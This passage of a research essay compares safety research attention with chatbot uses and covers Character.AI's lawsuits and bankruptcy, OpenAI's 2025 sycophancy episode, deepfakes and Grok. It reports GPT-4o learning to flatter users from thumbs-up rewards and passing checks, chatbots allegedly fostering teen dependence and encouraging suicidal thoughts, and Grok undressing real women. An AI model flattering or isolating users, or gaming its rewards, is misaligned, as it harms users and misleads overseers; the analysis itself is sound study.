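A ratio of 0.22 is hard to interpret without ratios for other uses. Medicine is a useful comparison because it has more prestige than chatbot romance and people often ask ChatGPT about their health. Rutgers University found that 10.2% of conversations in its panel were mainly about health and medicine. Strauss and colleagues counted papers on medicine and papers on "behavioral" risks, such as sycophancy and persuasion, and estimated what percentage of each group were safety papers. Their adjusted total was 693 safety papers.

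| | Medicine | Behavioral risks |
|---|---|---|
| Papers found | 62 | 22 |
| Safety papers among them | about 16 | about 8 |
| Share of all safety papers | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Share of ChatGPT use | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Attention ratio | 0.23 | 0.52 |

Medicine, the higher-status use, has the lower ratio. The shares of use come from different studies, one counting conversations and the other messages. If both shares come from the Rutgers panel, the order stays the same, with a ratio of about 0.27 for emotional support and about 0.13 for the rest of the broad health category. Medicine is also the larger use, and diseases that cause more DALYs tend to get less money per DALY, so its low ratio may reflect its size more than a lack of interest.

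Still, neither count of papers is a good measure of research on its use. The search terms for medicine were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", which suit research on AI for doctors. They could easily miss a paper about people asking a chatbot whether a rash is serious. None of the behavioral papers covered addiction or forming relationships, so a strict count would give companionship a ratio of zero. The comparison does show that companionship isn't the only use with a ratio well below 1, but it can't show which use is more neglected.

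The ratio for coding is even less stable. Strauss and colleagues found 52 papers on accuracy, a category that includes coding errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). About 29 of these were safety papers, or 4.1% of the total. UNU puts programming at 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, so if all 29 papers were about code, the ratio would be about 1. But most professional coding happens outside ChatGPT. On OpenRouter, programming made up more than 50% of tokens by late 2025, and with that figure the ratio would be about 0.08.

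Even on ChatGPT, the figure depends on the date. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% of requests to 4.6% by September 2026. If the share of research on these uses stayed the same, their attention ratio would nearly triple.

### Which conclusions hold

The ratios for companionship run from 0.02 to more than 2, but some of the inputs are more reasonable than others. Claude is a single product that people seldom use for company, so its logs can't represent AI use in general. Research and use also need matching definitions, so a broad count of papers should be compared with a broad measure of use. On that basis, with companionship at 2.3% of use, a ratio of 1 at the main AI conferences would require between 29 and 46 papers, depending on which total for safety research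 is right. Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten, so the ratio is below 1 unless their search missed at least about two thirds of the relevant papers.

Silva and Oduro may have missed that many papers if every paper on sycophancy counts, since their published word list doesn't include the term. They are much less likely to have missed that many papers specifically about attachment, loneliness or dependence. They found only about 24 narrow safety papers in six years that studied people at all. The claim about use therefore holds in a limited form: the main AI conferences publish less about people's dependence on chatbots than the amount of such use would suggest.

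The size of the gap is much less certain, and "a fifth" could as easily be a third or a twentieth. The calculation also doesn't support the claim that research as a whole neglects companionship, because a modest number of papers in human-computer interaction would close the gap. It doesn't support the explanation that companionship gets less than its share because more respectable uses get more than theirs, either.

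### Why there is no ratio for harm yet

A ratio of research to harm would be more useful to a funder than a ratio of research to use, because talking to a chatbot, unlike illness, isn't bad in itself. Calculating it would require something like a DALY for AI. The disease figures that Gillum and colleagues used came from death certificates, estimates of new cases and reviews of epidemiological studies, with standard weights for how disabling each condition is. For companion apps, researchers would need to know how many users the apps harm, how badly and for how long. They would also need weights to compare, say, a month of compulsive use with a psychotic episode. To measure net harm, they would have to subtract the apps' benefits as well, which isn't necessary for a disease such as lung cancer.

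All this would give only the harm from companion apps. To calculate their share of all harm from AI, someone would also have to estimate the harm from every other use and decide whether to include catastrophes that haven't happened. Suppose companion apps caused the loss of 100,000 healthy years of life annually, and that this was a tenth of all the harm AI now does (both numbers are invented). With 0.5% of the research, their attention ratio for harm would be 0.05, which looks like severe neglect.

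A 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people with an average of 40 years left to live adds an expected loss of 320 million healthy years annually. Including this loss reduces companion apps' share of the total harm to about 0.03% and raises their ratio to about 16, which looks like far too much research. Two people could agree on every measured effect of companion apps and still get these opposite answers, because they disagree about the probability of a catastrophe or about whether to include it.

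## Character.AI: when the users, the harms and the research arrived

Character.AI's history gives one measure of how long research takes to catch up with a new product. An attention ratio can't show this delay because it compares research with use at a single moment. The app gained millions of users within months, and several families blamed it for harm to their children. The lawsuits and a bankruptcy have made many dates and figures public.

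| Year | Users | Reported harm | Research on the platform | Companies and governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Website opens in September | – | – | – |
| 2023 | Millions by March | A 13-year-old user dies in November; her parents sue in 2025 | – | – |
| 2024 | No reliable figure | A 14-year-old user dies in February; his mother sues in October | – | States begin to investigate |
| 2025 | More than 20 million a month | Three more families sue in September | Risk assessment in April, large survey of adults in mid-2025 | FTC inquiry in September; open-ended chat for under-18s ends in November |
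| 2026 | About 12 million a month | Kentucky alleges wider harm to children | Several studies of users | Settlements, a Californian law and Kentucky's suit in January; bankruptcy in October |

The dashes in the research column are provisional, since a small early study could easily have gone unnoticed.

### "It's just entertainment"

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who ran the loneliness experiments) worked on chatbots at Google before they founded Character.AI in 2021. Google kept their systems, Meena and LaMDA, from the public at the time. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview with a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, Shazeer said that large companies face too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit against the company and both founders, alleges that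 Google held LaMDA back over unresolved safety concerns and that the founders knew this when they left to sell something similar. The two accounts are compatible, because harm to users would also damage Google's brand.

Shazeer also explained why the company had started with friends. He said a medical product would take much longer to launch because its makers would have to be very careful about false information, but friends could be launched quickly: "It's just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature." When Wang remarked that self-driving cars have to meet a different standard, Shazeer asked what standard people apply to a comic book.

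Shazeer was assuming that AI is dangerous mainly when people rely on false statements, so a use that doesn't need accuracy carries little risk. This holds for much of what people do on Character.AI. Kieserman and colleagues found that users mainly wanted stories and role-play, and nobody suffers if a wizard in a story gets the date of a battle wrong. But a chatbot can do harm without getting any facts wrong, for example by urging a lonely teenager to talk to nobody else. Unlike a comic book, it can tailor what it says to the person using it and what they have just confided.

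The separation between friends and doctors didn't last either. Shazeer thought an AI doctor would need a slow launch, but users of Character.AI, which he had launched fast, could create a character with any profession, and some characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a news report on the states' court filing, mentions a case that Pennsylvania's medical board brought in May 2026 over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

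This was foreseeable, because the company's backers saw serious uses as a selling point. *Investing in Character.AI* (Wang, 2023), published six months before the interview, praised Wang's own "AI Life Coach", listed mental health among the possible applications and quoted a user who had received emotional support from characters. Shazeer told Wang that people wanted to talk about everything and that the company avoided tuning the model for any particular use. A company that encourages users to bring their real problems to a chatbot can't rely on them to treat it as fiction.

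### Two hours a day

Kentucky dates the website's launch to 16 September 2022 and the phone app's to 23 May 2023. By March 2023, Wang was reporting "millions of users" who spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. Later that year, The Decoder's *Unicorn startup Character.AI struggles with waifus and copyrights* reported about 5 million app users and more than 200 million visits a month. Kentucky, using 2025 statistics, puts the number of monthly users at more than 20 million.

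*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports the latest count, from a sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. He put monthly users at about 12 million and their average use at 120 minutes a day. The apparent fall from 20 million may partly reflect the restrictions on under-18s, but Adams didn't say when the company counted.

The two-hour average has barely changed since 2023, and each time it has come from someone with an interest in making the app look popular. If it applied to every monthly user on every day, the total would be enormous:

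12 million × 2 hours × 30 days = 720 million hours a month

Kentucky cites an August 2025 press report that users spent more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting, or about 33 million hours. The two-hour daily average implies a total more than 20 times as large. Most likely, that average covers only days when people open the app, or only the most devoted users. At two hours a day, about 560,000 people would account for 33 million hours a month.

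The lower total also fits better with Qian and colleagues' traffic data, which imply about 21 million hours a month for all mixed-use companion websites. If 720 million were right, people would spend far more time on Character.AI alone than on all the companionship and role-play on ChatGPT, and the attention ratio for hours would be much lower than the earlier estimate of about 0.1. Even if the lower total is right, half a million people could be using the app far more than anyone did in the month-long ChatGPT trial.

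### Deaths, lawsuits and settlements

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed the first wrongful death lawsuit against Character.AI in October 2024. Juliana's parents sued in September 2025, 22 months after her death. Dating the harm from the first lawsuit would therefore place it almost a year too late.

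Garcia alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Juliana's parents alleged that chatbots had sexual conversations with her and that she withdrew from family and friends after she began using the app. Kentucky cites a report by the TV programme *60 Minutes* that Juliana mentioned suicidal intentions 55 times and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. Other families alleged that chatbots had led children to harm themselves or exposed them to sexual material.

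The company settled these cases in early 2026 for an undisclosed amount, according to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A settlement is not an admission, and no court decided whether a chatbot caused either death. In a preliminary ruling in the Florida case in May 2025, the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The company then sought permission to appeal, arguing that its users have a constitutional right to receive information from AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025).

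State investigations haven't produced a court finding either. The states told the bankruptcy court that they had found possible violations, including weak age checks, misleading claims about safety and minors' exposure to sexual and violent content. Kentucky's lawsuit of 8 January 2026 was the first any state had brought over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The lawsuit alleges that the company put growth ahead of children's safety.

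### Age limits, a state law and investigations

On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 on 24 November. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, *Newsweek*) quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

The Kentucky Attorney General says the company had until then relied on whatever birthdate a user typed in, and alleges that children could still get around the new checks. The states also complain that the restriction is voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it, and that it doesn't cover Stories, a feature in which users set up scenes between characters.

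California had passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, a few weeks before the announcement. Since January 2026 it has required operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators will also have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which should give researchers a figure that companies have rarely published. The rules for minors have the same weakness as Character.AI's own, because a child who passes as an adult doesn't get the reminders.

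Several states began investigating after Garcia's lawsuit, and the FTC followed with questions in September 2025. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs. They used "sycophancy," a term from safety research, to describe a consumer complaint.

### Bankruptcy and the users' data

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company mainly blamed the high cost of developing and running its technology. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it also cited "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as a contributing cause. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy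 Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

The company's accounts support this explanation. From January to August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Lawsuits and regulators did put off investors, according to Rijo, and the company needed investors because it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The alleged harms may therefore have hastened the bankruptcy, but the app would have lost money even without them.

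Disney opened the sale by bidding $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, but did not bid for the app. It won the licence at that price. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by an investment firm, won the app, the brand and the AI models. Character.AI values that bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales still need a judge's approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

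The users' conversations would go to the new owner along with the app. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer. Five concern how the product works:

- age checks that don't rely only on a declared birthdate
- limits on minors' open-ended chats
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human

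The remaining conditions concern data. The states want a privacy programme, advertising opt-outs that work across devices, a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale, and a ban on training models on chats beyond what users or parents agreed to. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of the nine conditions appeared in the standard contract the company filed for bidders in November. A larger group of 42 attorneys general then objected to the sale of the data.

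After the auction, the company announced that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to the buyer. This answers part of the objection, but the company can exclude only the minors it knows about. In March 2025, 2.1 million of 21.6 million US accounts, or about 10%, had a declared age under 18. About half of the keen users in Blake and colleagues' Discord study were under 18, which makes the states' suspicion that many children registered as adults more plausible.

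The chats are also some of the best evidence of how the app affected people. Letting users delete them would protect privacy but destroy part of that evidence. None of the nine conditions lets independent researchers study the data first, even with users' consent.

### How late the research was

Among the sources Kentucky cites, the earliest substantial safety study of Character.AI is a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, dated 10 April 2025. Common Sense Media warned that the chatbots formed emotional bonds with users but lacked effective guardrails, and rated the app an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers. Zhang and colleagues released their first survey of adult users a few months later, and the journal article followed in August 2026. The table gives the delay in months to the assessment and to the journal article.

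| Counting from | Until the risk assessment | Until the journal article |
|---|---|---|
| The website's launch, September 2022 | 31 | 47 |
| Millions of users, March 2023 | 25 | 41 |
| Juliana Peralta's death, November 2023 | 17 | 33 |
| The first wrongful death lawsuit, October 2024 | 6 | 22 |

The delay from mass use to the first assessment was therefore about two years, or less if there was an earlier study that Kentucky didn't cite. Leventov had already warned about AI romance in a July 2023 post, two months before Shazeer's interview. The assessment came much sooner after the lawsuit than after the app became popular, which suggests that publicity about a death drew more attention than the number of users did. But one case can't establish this, and the assessors may have begun work before Garcia sued.

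Some of the delay was unavoidable because a good survey takes time to run and publish. Juliana Peralta died less than 14 months after the website opened and less than six months after the phone app came out. Even researchers who started on launch day might not have had results by then. Testing before release could have been quicker than a survey, and outsiders could have run their own tests in the first week by opening an account with a teenager's birthdate, without any data from the company.

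Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18 users nine months before the journal article appeared, and the article covered only adults. The company and the states had to decide what to do about teenagers without a good measurement of how the app affected them. Research on other companion apps may have taken longer to arrive, because few of them have faced lawsuits as widely reported as Garcia's.

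## Uses of chat assistants and image generators that testing missed

Character.AI sold its characters as entertainment, so it knew from the start that people would talk to them for fun or company. The makers of general assistants and image generators have to guess how people will use their products, and they choose their tests based on those guesses. In 2025, a version of ChatGPT that flattered people who confided in it passed OpenAI's tests. Some years earlier, experts on deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings made with AI) worried a great deal about fakes of politicians, while nearly all the deepfake videos online were pornographic.

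### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) traces the problem to the rewards used in training. The model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers on signals such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

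A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it is a useful signal. But people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the original signals and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows the combined scores (all the numbers are invented).

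| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Training starts to favour flattery somewhere between 30% and 50%, although nobody has asked for it. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened, and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed the use of memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

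### Why the checks passed it

The update went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Experts trying the model | How its replies felt in use | Some found it slightly "off" |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users, also questions about suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
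| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because the experts were uneasy about it, but released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because the new reward had trained the model to give replies that earned a thumbs-up, and thumbs-up ratings were among the things the trial measured. A model that had learned to please people at their expense would do well in both training and the trial.

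OpenAI already had research projects on emotional reliance and on models that mirror the user, and it had published its trial with MIT the month before. But this work had not yet led to a test that a model had to pass before release. Counting OpenAI's papers would therefore have missed the most important gap, which was between its researchers and the people deciding on releases.

OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been "a primary focus". That may be partly because relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages in the company's large study of ChatGPT use, so a team that ranked uses by volume would have ranked them low. The low volume is less convincing as an excuse, because anyone who had read the MIT trial knew that some users were becoming dependent.

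The company promised to consider blocking a release over a model's personality, reliability or tendency to deceive, even when user trials looked good and the evidence of a problem came from testers' impressions.

### Estimates of distress among users

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The third column applies these percentages to the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in mid-2025.

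| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 490,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

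To get these numbers, OpenAI defined each problem, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and searched its data for matching conversations. But a system searching for something very rare will raise many false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users show a sign of a problem, and the system catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. The estimated rate would be 0.09%, and more than half of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the false alarm problem and warns that small changes in method could change its estimates a lot, but it doesn't give its error rates.

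Even perfect detection wouldn't show whom ChatGPT had harmed, and the chatbot may have helped some of these people. The attachment figure comes closest to measuring harm from the product, because OpenAI looked for attachment at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. But it probably misses people whose attachment doesn't show in their messages. If users sent 25 messages a week on average, the shares in the table imply that flagged users averaged about five flagged messages each. Someone who chats to ChatGPT about football every evening instead of seeing friends might send no messages that would be flagged.

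### What OpenAI tests now

In the same October announcement, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 2025 ChatGPT model, released before these two tests existed, with an October version trained to respond better. The scores are the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules.

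| Test | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built the tests from cases that its models handled badly, so these are not failure rates for ordinary chats. But it built the older tests the same way, and the August model did far better on those than on the two things OpenAI hadn't been testing. Less than two months after that version came out, OpenAI had a model that passed more than nine times in ten, so the problem was fairly easy to reduce, at least as the tests define it.

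The clinicians rated the model less favourably than the automated grader did. They found 42% fewer undesirable answers than with GPT-4o in conversations about emotional reliance, and 39% fewer in conversations about mental health. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the automated grader's score of 97.6% may be more precise than the experts' idea of a good answer.

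OpenAI kept both tests for its next model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests of long conversations about self-harm or violence in which the danger isn't apparent from any single message. It also describes separate tests for users under 18, covering emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and dangerous or age-restricted goods and activities. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories. OpenAI also trained Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users believed to be minors or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships.

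This is a large change from April 2025, but emotional reliance is still missing from the card's opening summary, which shows what OpenAI considers most important. The summary's seven points deal mainly with cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. The tests also score what the model writes, not what happens to the user, so a model could score well by gently recommending friends and family in every reply to someone who talks to it for six hours a day.

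OpenAI has since introduced a safeguard for risks that become clear only over time. It would suit emotional reliance well, but so far it covers only self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI suggests further uses only in biology and cybersecurity.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they argued in the complaint that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. On the day they sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, in which it said it needed to strengthen safeguards in long conversations.

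Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, although people sometimes connect his case with it. If GPT-4o contributed to his death, it was an earlier version that OpenAI had not withdrawn, so rolling back the update would not have fixed the problem his parents describe.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. Even if ChatGPT recommended help that often, it could still have said something dangerous at other times, so the count alone doesn't refute the parents' case.

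The lawsuit is still at an early stage, and no court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In February 2026 a judge joined it with 11 others for shared pre-trial handling, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported this and Adam's father opposed it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by July, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the proceedings could last years. In August the court approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

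Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and four more individual cases followed the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI describes the April episode as an accident of training, but it also concedes that testers had noticed something wrong and that good user ratings outweighed their doubts.

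### Deepfakes: fears about politics, abuse of women

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who posted fake pornographic videos of actresses on Reddit in 2017. Much of the expert discussion of deepfakes, however, soon turned to politics. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI and Oxford, listed fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks among its political threats. In June 2019, the US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes as a national security problem.

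That autumn Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake-detection tools, published *The State of Deepfakes* (2019). The company had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them non-consensual pornography. All the people depicted on the pornographic sites it analysed were women. The four largest sites devoted to such videos had more than 134 million views in total.

The 96% is a share of the videos that Deeptrace found, and it doesn't measure the harm that deepfakes did. Sites that specialise in pornography are easy to find and count, whereas a political fake may circulate in private messages. One convincing fake on the eve of an election could affect millions of people. That fear had some basis, since in January 2024 a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. But in 2019 the political danger was mostly a forecast, while thousands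 of sexual deepfake videos of real women already existed.

Some experts had anticipated this. Before the Reddit videos became known, the legal scholars Clare McGlynn, Erika Rackley and Ruth Houghton argued in *Beyond 'Revenge Porn'* (2017) that sexual images altered to include someone's likeness are a form of image-based sexual abuse. Mary Anne Franks and Danielle Citron had campaigned for years for laws against sharing intimate images without consent. Citron and Robert Chesney's *Deep Fakes* (2019), an influential article on privacy, democracy and national security, covered sexual exploitation as well as elections.

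Citron also testified at the 2019 hearing and described how, in 2018, people trying to silence the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub spread a fake sex video of her. This was sexual abuse with a political purpose, so sorting deepfakes into political and sexual ones can be misleading. In October 2019 California lawmakers addressed both kinds, passing one law on deepfakes of election candidates and another that let people sue over sexual deepfakes.

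### From nudification apps to Grok

The early videos mostly targeted famous women. "Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, made it easy to abuse a classmate or colleague. In 2020 Sensity (formerly Deeptrace) reported that users of one service on the messaging app Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. The research company Graphika counted over 24 million visitors to 34 providers of such images in September 2023. That is close to the 29 million monthly visitors to romantic and sexual companion sites that Qian and colleagues found in early 2025.

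General image generators needed a different kind of precaution, because people also use them for innocent purposes, and some developers took it. When OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, it had removed explicit pictures from the training data, and at first it did not let users upload photographs of realistic faces. At least one leading company had planned for this abuse well before it became a public spectacle on Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

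Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or less. Grok posted the result publicly, often under her own post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the requests behind the images, so its estimate doesn't show how many depicted real people without their consent. Even a small fraction of those images would far exceed the number of videos in Deeptrace's count.

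X first let only paying customers generate images in replies, and then said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had begun investigations. The European Union opened its own later that month. xAI had reason to foresee this use. Its rules already forbade pornographic depictions of real people, and journalists had reported in August 2025 that its video generator produced topless footage of Taylor Swift.

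The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring people to label them. A label can keep viewers from being deceived, but it does little for a girl whose classmates are sharing a nude of her that they all know is fake. In 2026 the EU amended the act to ban nudification apps and AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission, the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, which is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. The ban gives regulators power over companies that sell in Europe, but they will find it harder to stop someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

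### Harm to users and harm to strangers

In both cases, the relevant knowledge existed before the worst publicity, but it was not part of the decisions about what to release. OpenAI's own researchers were studying emotional reliance, and legal scholars had for years described sexual deepfakes as abuse.

The two uses cause harm in different ways. Someone who confides in ChatGPT usually means no harm, and the danger comes from replies that are too agreeable. OpenAI can reduce that danger by changing how the model replies. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague is getting what he asked for, so a model that complies more readily makes the problem worse. The developer has to refuse his request, and the law has to deal with him if he uses another tool.

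This difference also affects who appears in the data. People who become dependent on a chatbot are its users, so the company can find them in its logs or ask them how they are. Women in deepfakes may never have opened the app. Counts of users or hours leave them out, and a satisfaction survey would record only the opinion of the person abusing them. An attention ratio based on exposure would therefore understate the case for studying nudification, even if its use were measured accurately.

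However, deliberate abuse is easier to test for than dependence. A tester can use photos of consenting volunteers to find out in an afternoon whether an image generator will undress people. Finding out whether an assistant makes people dependent on it takes at least weeks, and the longest trials so far have not settled the question.

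## Whether prestige explains the gap

Critics who blame prestige think researchers could study companion apps but prefer subjects that impress their colleagues. That would explain the shortage of papers at the main AI conferences, but so would companies holding all the data or psychologists already doing the work. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to find a case where they would lead to different outcomes.

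Either a topic or a method can have low prestige. A paper on chatbot girlfriends might sound frivolous whatever it contains, and interviewing people might earn a computer scientist little credit even on a respectable topic. Critics usually mean the prestige of the topic, but the evidence from AI is mostly about methods.

### How doctors rank diseases

The best measurements of a topic's status come from medicine. *Do diseases have a prestige hierarchy?* (Album and Westin, 2008) reports a 2002 survey of senior doctors, general practitioners and final-year medical students in Norway. About 880 people replied. They rated 38 diseases and 23 specialities from 1 to 9 according to how much prestige they thought most health personnel would give each one, rather than their own opinion. This is the right measure here because a researcher's career depends on what colleagues think.

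Heart attacks, leukaemia and brain tumours ranked near the top, and fibromyalgia (chronic, widespread pain) and anxiety neurosis near the bottom. Album and Westin concluded that doctors give more prestige to diseases of vital organs in the upper body that call for fast, invasive, high-technology treatment, especially in young or middle-aged patients. Dependence on a chatbot would probably rank low by these standards because it develops slowly and nobody treats it with surgery, although the youth of many users would raise its rank.

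Such rankings can last for decades. *Stability and change in disease prestige* (Album, Johannessen and Rasmussen, 2017) compared surveys from 1990, 2002 and 2014 and found the same three diseases at the top each time. Stroke moved the most, climbing from 33rd to 23rd. Stroke treatment became more urgent and technical over those years, so a topic may gain status when people find something impressive to do about it.

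None of this shows that doctors do less research on diseases they look down on. Album and colleagues say only that prestige may influence decisions. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (Best, 2012) comes closer to showing an effect, using data on US government funding for 53 diseases over 19 years. Campaigns by patient groups changed how the money was distributed and gave judgements about which patients deserved help more influence on policy. According to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*, stigmatised diseases such as lung and liver cancer, which people often blame on smoking and drinking, got smaller funding increases than a model based on deaths and lobbying predicted.

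Funders might make a similar judgement about adults who fall in love with chatbots. But Best studied decisions made under political pressure, not researchers choosing their own topics, and the stigma was attached to the patients. The same process could even favour research on teenagers, because bereaved parents are sympathetic campaigners.

Prestigious diseases also tend to be easier to measure. *Disease prestige and the hierarchy of suffering*, an article in an Australian medical journal, quotes a 1943 discussion that tied a disease's prestige to whether doctors could locate the symptoms. Sykepleien, a Norwegian nursing magazine, lists clearly detectable signs and known causes among the features of high-prestige diseases. A blood test can help confirm a heart attack, but there is no such test for fibromyalgia. If heart attacks attract more research, either prestige or ease of measurement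 could be the reason, and the same problem recurs in AI.

### What earns credit in machine learning

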